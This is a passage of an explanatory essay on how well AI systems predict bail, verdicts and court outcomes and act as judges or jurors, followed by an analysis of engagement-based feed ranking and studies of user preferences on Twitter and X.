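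Following the PSA automatically would probably have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge. In cases where the judge was not given the PSA, it recommended cash bail 36.5% of the time, far more often than the judge imposed it. For most of these extra cases, the records show how the defendant behaved without cash bail, which makes a stricter system like this easier to check. Ben-Michael and colleagues could not calculate the exact error rate of an automatic system, but the limits they could calculate showed that it would impose needless cash bail more often than the judge did. Llama 3, given the same facts about each defendant, was also harsher than the judge.

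How much this matters depends on how bad each error is relative to the other, as with needless hospital visits. For missed court dates, the data favoured the judge over the PSA if a needless bail demand was at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. For violent crime, the data favoured the judge if a needless bail demand was at least 0.35 times as bad as failing to demand bail from someone who then committed a violent crime. Many people would give needless bail less weight than that, and the trial does not settle the question for them.

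The Wisconsin result does not contradict the large gains that Kleinberg and colleagues simulated. They trained a more flexible model on New York's own records and estimated what would happen if it made the decisions, while the Dane County trial tested a nine-factor formula as advice. The trial is stronger evidence about the effect of adopting a typical score, but it covers only one county. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also describe a review of 22 non-randomised studies in which courts that adopted risk tools jailed somewhat fewer people, though more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. In Virginia, judges followed a sentencing tool less over time, which is some evidence against the fear that courts would come to rely on scores without thinking.

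### How the verdict leaks into the text

Predicting a verdict seems much closer to automating a judge's work than predicting a missed court date does. Many studies have reported high accuracy in predicting verdicts, for courts including the European Court of Human Rights and India's Supreme Court. Masha Medvedeva and Pauline McBride reviewed 171 papers that claimed to predict court decisions. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) explains that in many cases the model's input was the text of the final judgment, which includes the verdict. Relatively few of the papers forecast decisions that had not yet been made.

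Deleting the sentence that announces the result from a judgment does not fully hide the result from a model. A judge who has decided that an employer dismissed someone fairly may write that the employee "failed to" produce evidence, and may describe every warning the employee received because the warnings support the decision. The employee's original claim form might not have mentioned them. A model can learn to predict which side won from the judge's tone and selection of facts, without learning any employment law.

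*Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) measured this leak in 33,158 claims from UK employment tribunals. The models received a short description of each claim and a summary of the facts, about 80 words or word fragments long, and had to predict whether the claimant would win, lose or get some other result. A language model had written the summaries from the judgments, with instructions to leave out the outcome. Legal experts still found wording that revealed the outcome in 289 of the 1,128 test claims.

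The researchers used another language model to pick out 200 of the 5,000 three-word phrases their own model used, choosing those that might reveal the result, such as "claimant failed to". They then trained and tested their own model with and without those 200 phrases. The scores are macro F1, the measure used earlier for HealthBench's grader, multiplied by 100.

| Who or what made the predictions | Score |
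|---|---|
| Model trained and tested with all 5,000 phrases | 62.3 |
| The same model, with the 200 phrases removed from the test | 60.9 |
| Model retrained without the 200 phrases | 61.6 |
| Model trained only on the 200 phrases | 56.1 |
| Law PhD students with the same summaries | about 51 |

A model that used only 4% of the phrases beat the law students, who specialised in employment law. This is a good reason not to treat a win over human experts as evidence of legal skill. The students had only the same 80-word summaries as the model, so their low score also shows how much of a case those summaries leave out.

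Watson and colleagues conclude from the small drop after retraining that useful information remains when the obvious clues are gone. That is plausible, but the list of clues was rough. When a law professor and a PhD candidate checked 30 phrases, they agreed with each other on 73%, and the professor agreed with the language model on only 53%. So the 200 phrases probably missed some leaks, which would still help the retrained model. They also seem to include some legitimate information. For example, the model associated "unauthorised deduction from" with winning, but the phrase begins the name of a common claim about unpaid wages, which a claimant would know before the hearing.

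Language models add another possible leak. Many judgments are public, so a model's training data may include the decision or an article about it. The model could then appear to predict a result it had partly memorised. Removing the judgment from the prompt would not prevent this.

### Forecasts from earlier documents

The most direct solution is to use only documents written before the decision. Medvedeva and colleagues tried this for the European Court of Human Rights in 2021 and found that performance fell. Watson and colleagues note two possible causes. Early documents don't reveal the decision, and they may also lack facts that later influenced the court.

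A much larger test covers American civil cases, in which one party sues another. Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, used 835,190 filings and orders from 102,721 cases. After each document, their model estimated the probability that the plaintiff would win, lose or settle. They removed the document that recorded the outcome and everything filed on or after its date. They trained the model on the earliest 80% of cases and tested it on the latest 20%, so it had to predict newer cases from older ones, as it would if a lawyer used it.

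The model's forecasts were correct 61% of the time, compared with 45% for always predicting a settlement. When it gave a win or a loss a probability above 90%, it was right 97% of the time for wins and 95% for losses, but it made such confident forecasts for only about one document in 20. Overall, its predictions of a win were right 77% of the time, but it identified only 40% of the documents from cases that plaintiffs went on to win.

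The most useful information was the outcomes of similar earlier cases, which lawyers also often use to assess a new case. Details about the judge and the law firms added little. A simpler model that used only basic facts, such as the type of case and the kinds of parties, reached 58%. The extra text and case histories helped mainly with cases that were already fairly predictable, and made almost no difference for those that were hardest to predict.

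One might expect forecasts to improve as each side files its arguments and evidence. To test this, Lera and colleagues measured the uncertainty of each forecast by its entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of each of the three outcomes. The entropy H is 0 when the model is certain and about 1.10 when it gives all three outcomes the same probability. Probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% give about 0.80. Among cases of the same length, average entropy stayed between about 0.82 and 0.84 from the first documents to the last. Long cases were harder to predict from the start, and further filings did not make their outcomes easier to predict on average.

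The remaining uncertainty could mean that the law allows more than one result, or that the parties know things not in the public record. Lera and colleagues say they cannot distinguish between these explanations with their data. A third possibility is that a stronger model would find more in the same documents. Their method turned each filing into numerical features and forecast the result with decision trees, so it did not reason through the arguments as a current language model could.

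These figures do not measure how accurately a machine can reach verdicts. None of the cases was criminal, and about a third ended in a settlement, so no court decided who was right in those. Verdict predictors trained only on judgments also have a selective-labels problem, because their training data omits the disputes that the parties settled.

A forecast of a verdict can also rely on patterns that a court could not accept as reasons. Lera and colleagues point out that many cases in American state courts are routine claims by companies against people without a lawyer, and that some outcomes may be predictable just from who the parties are. An insurer can use that pattern when setting money aside for a lawsuit, but a judge has to decide each case on its facts and the law, not rule against a defendant because people without lawyers usually lose.

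## Language models as judges and jurors

A language model can read both sides' arguments and write a reasoned decision, which bail scores and verdict predictors cannot do. In two experiments, a model and American judges decided the same case, and the model followed the law more closely. The facts in both cases were already settled, leaving only a legal question. A criminal trial has to settle the facts first, and researchers have tested models much less on that.

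### Two experiments with federal judges

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal in a real war-crimes case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The judges read invented briefs about one simple question of law. The researchers varied whether a weak precedent (an earlier ruling on a similar point) supported or opposed the lower court's decision, and whether the defendant came across as sympathetic or unsympathetic.

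The rates at which judges upheld the decision differed by 45% between the two defendants, while the precedent had no detectable effect. Law professors had expected the precedent to matter more. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and policy but did not mention the defendant's character.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) repeated the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but sympathy did not. Judges had shown the opposite pattern, while law students in the same experiment had decided much like the model. Posner and Saran also asked the model to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and explicitly told it to consider sympathy. Its answers still treated the sympathetic facts as legally irrelevant, according to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary written by the chatbot Claude and edited by the two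 researchers.

The comparison included only 31 judges by Posner and Saran's count, or 32 by Spamann and Klöhn's, so about 16 judged each defendant. With so few judges, the true effect of sympathy could be much smaller or larger than 45%.

Posner and Saran's second experiment used a civil case about a car accident that Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, had given to 61 federal judges. The judges had 50 minutes to work out which state's law governed the claim, which determined whether a cap on damages applied. Klerman and Spamann set the lawsuit in either Wyoming or South Dakota and varied whether the accident's location and the parties' home state pointed to Kansas or Nebraska. Wyoming has a fixed rule of applying the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota's looser standard applies the law of the state with the most significant relationship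 to the dispute. OpenAI's GPT-5 reached the legally correct result in every case, compared with 52% for the judges.

A score of 52% may reflect a consistent preference rather than guessing. In an earlier version of their paper, Klerman and Spamann reported that many judges awarded full compensation even when the law seemed to require the cap. If the cap applied in half the versions of the case, a judge who always awarded full compensation would be right half the time.

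### Whether the judges were wrong

On one reading, the judges simply made mistakes. Being likeable does not improve a defendant's legal argument, and an injured driver's compensation should not depend on which judge hears the claim. Some judges in the accident case also made factual or legal errors, according to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's report on a lecture Posner gave in April 2026.

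On the other reading, experienced judges sometimes depart from a rule because it would give a bad result in the case before them. Posner pointed out that law students also apply rules rigidly, and asked whether anyone would want law students to be judges.

The experiments give this second reading only limited support. If the judges in the war-crimes appeal had good reasons to favour one defendant, they could have written them down. In the accident case, Klerman and Spamann found no evidence that sympathy for either side affected the decision, so mercy towards a particular person probably doesn't explain the awards. The judges may have disliked the cap itself, but lawmakers normally decide whether to cap damages. The argument for departing from the rule is more convincing where the law leaves room for judgment. Posner and Saran counted every departure from the law as an error, but they acknowledge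 that under a standard like South Dakota's, a judge may be using discretion that the law allows.

GPT-5's perfect score may also be partly due to its training data, because Klerman and Spamann published their study years before OpenAI released the model.

A larger study suggests that models have trouble balancing law and fairness. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals over about 50,000 decisions. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the rules when told to decide by justice, while people weighed both. Models asked to predict a judge's decision instead of making their own were somewhat less rigid, but still far more rigid than people.

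Posner's explanation is that models learn from published opinions, which contain only the official account of how judges decide. In the war-crimes appeal, for example, the reasons the judges gave did not mention the factor that most affected their decisions, so a model trained on those reasons could not learn it, whether or not it should.

Choosing between two states' laws is also a much narrower task than writing a full judgment. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and a Polish model attempted the qualifying exam for a Polish appeal board. They scored 70 to 74 points on the multiple-choice part, where the examiners expected more than 90%, and did worse on the written judgments. One of the judges who marked the judgments warned that a text "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". Models have improved since mid-2025. Ho and Martin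 (2026), in *An AI Playground for the Courts*, cite a blinded study in which contract law professors preferred AI answers to those of other professors in about 75% of comparisons.

### What a criminal trial adds

An appeal court usually accepts the facts the trial court found. At trial, the judge or jury has to work out those facts from witnesses who may be lying or mistaken. Suppose a shop assistant identifies a man as the person who robbed her. Under cross-examination, she says she saw the robber for about five seconds and that the police later showed her the man's photograph. The jurors have to decide how much of her confidence comes from the robbery and how much from the photograph. A model could consider the same question from a transcript. It would miss her hesitations and expression, but this may matter less than it seems, because people are generally poor at detecting lies from someone's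 manner.

Jurors also have to interpret gaps in the evidence. If the defendant's fingerprints are not on the till, he may be innocent, he may have worn gloves, or the police may not have checked. A model that receives only a list of the evidence may have no way to tell which.

The jury then has to decide whether the evidence proves guilt beyond reasonable doubt, which is different from deciding whether the defendant probably did it. *3D-printed models in the courtroom* reports on four mock juries that heard the same case. All but three of the jurors said they thought the defendant was guilty, yet two of the four juries acquitted her. A juror on one of the juries that acquitted her said, "we went against our actually natural instincts, which is guilty".

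A criminal verdict can convict an innocent person or acquit a guilty one, just as medical advice can cause a needless hospital visit or miss an emergency. If convicting an innocent person is r times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, convicting does less harm on average only when the probability of guilt is above r/(1 + r). The 18th-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. With r = 10, the threshold is about 91%. Courts generally refuse to express reasonable doubt as a number, so the developer of a machine juror would have to choose the threshold without official guidance.

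Courts also hear evidence in a particular order, usually the prosecution's first. Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, gave GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 simplified versions of six real Polish criminal cases and asked for a guilt rating from 1 to 10. They varied whether the incriminating evidence or the evidence of innocence came first. The order affected both models' ratings, although less for GPT-5.2. It had also affected people's ratings in an earlier experiment that included judges and prosecutors. Telling the models to think carefully or act as a legal expert did not reliably remove the effect.

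### Three chatbots as a jury

In October 2025, the University of North Carolina held a mock robbery trial with ChatGPT, Claude and Grok as the jurors. UNC School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial* (2025) reports that law students gave unscripted testimony and arguments, which the organisers converted to text and sent to the models during the trial.

The fictional defendant was a black 17-year-old. A white student testified that he had handed money to someone else because the defendant stood behind him with a menacing stare. The defendant said he had never moved towards the student and knew nothing about the robbery. The jurors had to decide whether the defendant had meant to help with the robbery or had merely been there.

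ChatGPT at first leaned towards conviction because the victim had identified the defendant immediately and consistently. Claude argued for acquittal, and Grok described itself as torn. After several rounds of discussion, all three chose "not guilty", on the grounds that the defendant's presence did not prove shared intent.

Joseph Kennedy, the law professor who acted as judge, had based the trial on a juvenile case in which he represented the defendant. In the real case, a judge quickly convicted the defendant and an appeal court upheld the conviction. The different outcome does not show which verdict was more accurate, because the students' testimony was new and the organisers held the trial only once. The models also worked only from text, although the accusation depended largely on how the defendant had stood and looked. A single judge decided the real case, so it provides no direct comparison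 with a human jury.

The philosopher Matthew Kotzen noticed that some models gave confidence scores of about 0.55 when their responses were undecided. If that number meant a 55% probability of guilt, it was far below any plausible threshold for conviction, and the model should have voted to acquit.

Another panellist, the law professor Eisha Jain, doubted that the models would consider jury nullification, in which jurors acquit despite the evidence because they think the case does not belong in a criminal court. The rigid rule-following in Posner and Saran's experiments gives her doubt some support. She also objected that real jurors draw on their own lives, for instance by remembering how they made decisions at 15, and do not talk as if presenting legal arguments.

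### Simulated jurors with assigned backgrounds

*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) tested model jurors on a larger scale with JuryBench, a set of 500 invented criminal cases released in September 2026. GPT-5.4 wrote the cases, the defendants' statements to the court and the profiles of 12 jurors, who ranged from very conservative to very liberal. A practising lawyer reviewed the cases and statements. Twenty models played the jurors and made 432,000 decisions, with and without the defendant's statement. Wu scored each verdict for severity from 0 (not guilty) to 15.

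The defendant's statement made no difference to the severity of the verdict in 68% to 86% of comparisons, depending on the model. For 15 of the 20 models, verdicts were slightly harsher on average when the defendant spoke. Some simulated jurors treated an expression of remorse as an admission of guilt.

A match between the juror's and defendant's backgrounds had a more consistent effect than emotion or remorse. Wu gave each juror an ideology score from −5 (conservative) to +5 (liberal), and scored each defendant on the same scale by the ideology of the jurors likely to sympathise. The match is the product of the two scores, so a juror at +4 has a match of 12 with a defendant at +3 and −12 with a defendant at −3. With most models, a statement helped the defendant more when the match was higher. Conservative jurors also gave harsher verdicts than liberal ones.

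Wu notes that studies of human juries have found similar patterns. But each model had instructions to play a particular kind of person, so the results may show only that models can act out political stereotypes. They are not evidence that a model without an assigned background would favour particular defendants. The cases also have no correct verdicts, so the benchmark cannot measure accuracy. The benchmark is more useful to a lawyer rehearsing a defence than to a court considering machine jurors.

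### Whether model jurors persuade one another

The JuryBench jurors never spoke to one another. In *12 Angry AI Agents*, Ersoz (2026) had models deliberate by recreating the film *12 Angry Men*, in which one juror gradually persuades the other 11 to acquit. Each of the 12 model jurors received the evidence and a character from the film, including that character's biases and, in two of the three conditions, an initial vote. They voted after every 12 turns of discussion. A run ended when they all agreed or when three votes in a row brought no change. The table shows the average number of times a juror changed their vote per run.

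| Condition | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned initial votes | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Assigned votes, with an instruction to be open-minded | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| No assigned votes | 0.7 | 3.3 |

The jurors failed to agree in 17 of the 18 runs. In the other run, Llama 4 Scout jurors without assigned votes acquitted the defendant. Ersoz suggests that GPT-4o was more rigid because OpenAI had trained it more heavily on human ratings, but the two models differ in many other ways and each condition had only three runs. Ersoz also considers a simpler explanation, that the instruction to play a stubborn character made the models stubborn. The chatbots in North Carolina, which apparently had no characters to play, did change their positions.

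Other simulations copy more of a court's structure. *SAMVAD* (2025) simulates an Indian court in which one model argues for the prosecution and another for the defence, both using a library of legal texts. A third instructs the deciding models on the standard of proof before they debate. Agreement among the deciding models would not prove that they deliberate well, because a model may give in to the majority without a good reason. Researchers could test how well they deliberate by giving one of them a decisive fact in some runs and a false argument in others, then checking whether the rest accept the fact and reject the argument.

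### What courts use now

Judges mostly use AI for research and drafting, not for verdicts. Ho and Martin report a 2026 survey of 112 US federal judges in which more than 60% had used at least one AI tool for work, but only 22% used one weekly or daily. About 20% formally barred their staff from using AI. Posner describes a case in which an appeals judge asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, although the answer did not affect the outcome.

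In *Judging AI* (2025), the federal judge Xavier Rodriguez describes testing AI on the record of a Texas voting-rights trial, which had about 80 witnesses, nearly 1,000 exhibits and more than 5,000 pages of transcripts. Rodriguez had already decided the issue without a jury and published the findings. The software used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to summarise the documents, then write a draft from the summaries.

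Judge Rodriguez first asked for findings and legal conclusions on one claim, that a restriction on paid canvassing near postal ballots violated free speech. Only two or three of the draft's 12 pages were relevant, and some discussed parties no longer in the case. The draft used the same legal test as Rodriguez had, but Rodriguez suspected that this was only because the plaintiffs had filed more briefs than the defendants.

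In the second request, which was much more detailed, Rodriguez asked only for facts. The 10-page answer impressed Rodriguez with specific examples, such as an organisation that had cancelled candidate forums. However, Rodriguez had told the software to show how the restriction had limited the plaintiffs' speech, which was part of what they had to prove, and acknowledges building some judgments about the facts into the instructions. The test is therefore good evidence that a model could find support for a conclusion in a long record, but not that it could reach the conclusion itself. *The Law of Conservation of Judgment* (2024) argues more generally that using AI for legal decisions moves judgments about values to another stage of the process rather than eliminating them.

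Newer models need less guidance but can still miss relevant material. Ho and Martin asked Claude Fable 5 whether a US government agency had properly answered public objections to a change in its regulations. In 18 minutes, the model searched a file of 88,800 comments, processed more than 500,000 words and wrote a memo with citations. But it retrieved only the top 10 results of each search, so it may have missed important objections, and a judge who read only the memo would not know that.

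Two federal judges have acknowledged that their staff used AI to draft official orders that contained invented material. One of the orders described successful motions to dismiss as unsuccessful.

South Korea's Supreme Court is building its own language model for sentencing, trained on internal court data. The project has cost more than $7 million. Sentencing comes after the verdict, so the system would not decide who is guilty.

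### What the law allows

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, classes software as high-risk if courts use it to research and interpret facts and law or to apply the law to a particular case. Developers must design such software so that a person can oversee it and override its output. According to the Act's preamble, AI may support judges but not replace them, and final decisions "must remain a human-driven activity". Courts use a preamble to interpret a law, but it does not create duties by itself. The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest.

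The US federal courts' administrative office issued interim guidance in July 2025 that warns judges against delegating core judicial functions to AI. California lets each of its courts ban generative AI for its judges and staff. The US Constitution guarantees criminal defendants an impartial jury, and in the North Carolina mock trial the student defending the teenager argued that this means a human one. Kennedy denied her motion under an imaginary law from 2035, so it remains an open question whether the Constitution requires human jurors. On 30 November 2026, a federal judge in Illinois barred lawyers in her courtroom from using AI during arguments or trials, after one had read out a chatbot's answers to nearly all the judge's questions (Hürriyet Daily News' *US judge bars use of AI in her courtroom* (2026)).

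Margaret Satterthwaite, a United Nations special rapporteur, argues that the right to an independent and impartial tribunal already requires access to a human judge, according to HackerNoon's *Courts Are Drowning in Cases*. Her interpretation of human rights law does not bind national courts.

### Whether a verdict needs an accountable person

Kennedy opposes AI jurors in criminal cases because people want and need other people to judge them when their liberty is at stake. On this view, a machine should not decide guilt even if it makes fewer mistakes than a jury.

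One argument for this view, that a convicted person deserves to know the real reasons for the verdict, doesn't clearly favour people over models. Posner objects that the reasons a model gives may not be what led to its decision. But the same was true of the judges in the war-crimes appeal, whose written reasons left out the defendant's character, and juries in England and the United States usually give no reasons at all.

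Another argument for human judges is that someone must answer for a wrong decision, but judges answer for very little personally. Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued* reports that a US federal court upheld the judge's immunity. The main remedies are appeals and professional discipline. In March 2026, a California appeal court reprimanded a trial judge for signing an order without checking its citations, according to Saxena's *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (2026). An appeal court could also overturn a machine's decision, but appeal courts rarely hear the witnesses again, so they are poorly placed to correct a mistake about whom to believe.

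The jury's independence is harder to replace. Jurors can refuse to convict under a law they consider cruel, and no official can order them to do otherwise. A government that controlled a machine juror could change the outcome of thousands of trials by rewriting one instruction. This is a practical concern, because Katz and Zamir found that a few words about whether to follow law or justice greatly changed the models' decisions.

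Supporters of automation can reply that many people do not get careful human judgment now. Kennedy points out that most American defendants accept a plea bargain instead of going to trial, so without a machine's verdict they may get no verdict at all. Saxena reports that some American judges handle more than 100 cases in a morning and that three-quarters of litigants have no lawyer. *When and How Should Courts Use AI* (2024) argues that AI is easier to justify in lower courts than in the US Supreme Court because lower courts have far more cases and less time for each. But a judge who approves machine-written decisions without time to check them is accountable for them only in name.

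The argument from cost is strongest in private disputes. In *We Built Judge.ai. And You Should Buy It*, Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025) advertise their AI arbitrator at a flat price of $10,000 instead of $100,000 and say that it performs as well as human arbitrators. This is a sales claim, but two companies that agree in advance to use the service can decide for themselves whether the saving is worth the risk, whereas a criminal defendant has not chosen to be in court.

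Human inconsistency is a stronger reason to consider automation. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a study in which Louisiana judges gave young offenders longer sentences in the week after the state university's football team unexpectedly lost. It also reports that people disagreed with one another about legal questions much more than models did. But how much models agree depends on the question. *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which researchers asked five models whether to break a contract when a more profitable opportunity came up. GPT-5 recommended breaking it every time, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so only 3.9% of the time. A court that adopted one model could treat similar cases alike, but the result might depend on which company supplied the model, and the model would repeat any systematic error in every similar case.

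If juries reached the wrong verdict in 5% of trials and a model did so in 2%, juries would make 300 more errors over 10,000 trials, and some of those would send innocent people to prison. Anyone who insists on human verdicts regardless of accuracy has to accept those extra errors. But nobody can measure the two error rates, because in most contested trials the truth never becomes certain. DNA tests have exposed some wrongful convictions, but only in cases where testable evidence survived. Until there is a better way to check verdicts, a claim that a model is more accurate than a jury is too uncertain to justify giving up the jury's independence.

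## Recommending what people would value on reflection

Courts often never find out whether a verdict was right. People who follow a recommendation can usually find out whether it was worth following, but most recommendation systems learn from what people do in the first few seconds. A student in the 2018 report by Evans and colleagues wants a lecture on recent Chinese history that would pass a fact-check, but the system learns which lectures people click on and like. A person's considered preference is what they would choose or endorse after reflection, which for the student is the lecture they would pick after checking all of them.

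Clicks can differ from considered preferences because people lack information or self-control. A student may not know that a lecture is full of errors, or may watch two hours of celebrity gossip despite knowing it is a poor use of an evening. For some content, neither problem matters much. Evans and colleagues allow that fast judgments may predict quite well whether a video is entertaining. They are concerned with content that people want to rate highly even after careful thought, such as material for a degree or a business decision.

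### How a recommender ranks items

Users of X, formerly Twitter, write about 400 million posts a day and read only a few hundred each, according to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*. A ranking system has to choose which few hundred. The notes that X (2026) published with its code describe a common method. The system first gathers candidates, some from accounts the user follows and some that resemble posts the user has engaged with before. A model then predicts how likely the user is to take each of a list of actions, such as liking the post, replying, sharing it, following its author or reporting it. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results:

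score = Σ weight × P(action)

Reporting a post or blocking its author has a negative weight. The posts with the highest scores go to the top, after some adjustments, such as one that stops a single author from filling the feed.

*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's AI-assisted reading of the code, gives the weight of a like as 0.5, a reply as 5 and a report as −234. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a post, a 2% chance of replying and a 0.1% chance of reporting it. The like adds 0.05 and the reply 0.10, but the report subtracts 0.234, so the post's score is below zero. Reports need a large weight because they are so rare.

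Weights also determine how much the system learns from passive behaviour. Twitter's 2023 formula apparently ignored how long people pause on a post while scrolling. Computer scientist Arvind Narayanan welcomed this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, arguing that rewarding pauses promotes trashy content that people can't help staring at. The 2026 list, however, includes the time a user spends on a post. By the developer's reading, each predicted second adds 0.004, so about two predicted minutes count as much as a like predicted with certainty.

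Watch time has other faults as a proxy. *Mend the Measurement Gap* (2026) points out that it depends on the video's length and includes the time before viewers realise they aren't interested.

An invented example with three lectures shows how the method could fail the student. The weights are 1 for a click, 5 for a like and 10 for a share. The last column is the rating out of 10 that the student would give after five hours of fact-checking.

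| Lecture | P(click) | P(like) | P(share) | Score | Considered value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatic account of a secret deal | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.70 | 3 |
| Seminar on provincial archives | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.25 | 9 |
| Inaudible recording | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0 | 0.06 | 0 |

Ranking by clicks alone gives the same order as the full score, with the dramatic account first, while ranking by considered value puts the seminar first. All three rankings put the inaudible recording last. The errors in the dramatic account don't affect its score because the people who click, like and share it haven't checked it.

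A developer could add a weighted prediction of considered value to the sum. If the model correctly predicted 0.9 for the seminar and 0.3 for the dramatic account, any weight above 0.75 would put the seminar first, because the weight times the difference of 0.6 must exceed the gap of 0.45. If a weaker model predicted 0.6 and 0.5, the weight would have to exceed 4.5. At that weight, the model's mistakes about other lectures would also have a large effect on the ranking.

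### A user with two selves

The self-control problem has a simple mathematical model. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, start from a guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips at a party. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping that someone would take it away. With a bowl of salad, refilling would probably be right. (Kleinberg and Mullainathan also worked on the New York bail study.)

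In the model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. The reflective self gets an average value v from each video and gives up W, the value of spending that time on something else. After each video, the reflective self still wants more with probability q. Once it has had enough, further videos are worth nothing to it. Each video also has a probability p of making the impulsive self want another, in which case the user watches the next one without stopping to think.

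A session therefore has two phases. In the first, the reflective self is still interested. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) videos on average, and each brings a net benefit of v − W. In the second, only the impulsive self keeps the user watching. This lasts p/(1 − p) videos on average, and each costs W. Adding the phases gives:

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

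The reflective self decides whether to open the app, and doesn't open it if the expected benefit is negative. The table shows the formulas' results for v = 1.5 and W = 1.

| Kind of content | q | p | Videos watched | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No impulsive pull | 4/5 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Some pull | 4/5 | 1/2 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Strong pull | 4/5 | 2/3 | 7 | 0.5 |
| Very strong pull | 4/5 | 3/4 | 0 | 0 |
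| No pull, but longer-lasting interest | 5/6 | 0 | 6 | 3.0 |

The second and last rows both show six videos, but the user benefits twice as much in the last. A platform that measures only session length can't tell them apart. If it increases the pull a little at a time, viewing rises from five videos to six to seven, and then the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only the pull varies, the amount that maximises viewing leaves the user with no net benefit. In this example, the user is then watching 7.5 videos.

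More tempting content can also be better. Suppose the average value rises with p, so that v = 1.5 + 0.8p. The user's benefit then rises from 2.5 with no pull to 3.5 when p is 0.5, and falls after that. Viewing keeps increasing until p is about 0.86, where the user watches nearly 11 videos and gains nothing. More viewing is therefore a sign of greater benefit only while p is below 0.5.

In the model, the platform's only goal is to help its users, so the harm comes from misreading their behaviour. Advertising revenue could make matters worse, but removing it would not solve the problem. A browser plug-in that reordered the feed on the user's behalf would make the same mistake if it learned from the same behaviour.

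The model assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the real ones and that this self knows roughly how valuable the content is, but the student doesn't know how valuable the lectures are. If errors reduce the true value of each lecture from 1.5 to 0.8, watching five of them leaves the student worse off by 1 in total, even with no impulsive pull. The student would keep coming back, because nothing in the lectures reveals the mistake.

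### An audit of Twitter's ranking

A feed full of angry posts is weak evidence that the ranking exploits its users, because they may have chosen to follow angry people. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the ranking's effect from users' choices. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American Twitter users to install a browser extension that recorded the first 10 tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown them. The researchers also collected the 10 most recent tweets from accounts each person followed.

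Participants then saw all these tweets in random order. For each one, they said whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it, what emotions its author expressed, and, if it was political, how it made them feel about each side. The table gives the difference between answers for the ranked tweets and the recent ones in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely the answers were spread.

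| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Author expresses anger | +0.47 SD |
| Political tweet is partisan | +0.24 SD |
| Political tweet is hostile to the other side | +0.24 SD |
| Reader feels better about the other side | −0.17 SD |
| Reader wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 SD |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 SD |

Overall, people slightly preferred the tweets selected by the ranking, so engagement contained some information about what they wanted. But for political tweets, they preferred the plain list of recent posts. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the ranking than without it. The two-selves model would predict this pattern if some political posts hold people's attention without being worth it to them, although the audit did not test the model.

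Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from each person's roughly 20 tweets. They scored each tweet 1 if the person wanted more like it, −1 if not and 0 if indifferent, and kept the best 10. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's ranking. Nearly all of the change came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and tweets attacking the reader's own side. Tweets attacking the other side remained about as common. When they instead broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply without an increase in tweets from the reader's own side.

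This part of the study was exploratory, and the pool of tweets was small. Twitter's engagement ranking had picked about half of the pool, so it may have contained few polite posts from opponents. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

The answers were more deliberate than a click, but participants rated about 20 tweets in a row and presumably spent seconds on each, so these were still fast judgments by the 2018 report's definition. The audit therefore shows that two kinds of fast judgment differ. It provides no evidence about what people would have thought of a tweet after checking whether it was true.

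*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the feeds of 715 American users, collected in autumn 2024, with what those users said matters to them in life. A language model labelled the values each post expressed, such as tradition or caring for others. The study then measured the correlation between the order of each person's own values and the order in the posts, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. Posts from followed accounts matched the person's values moderately well, at 0.30. The values that X's ranking promoted had a correlation of −0.15 with the person's own, and the mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04).

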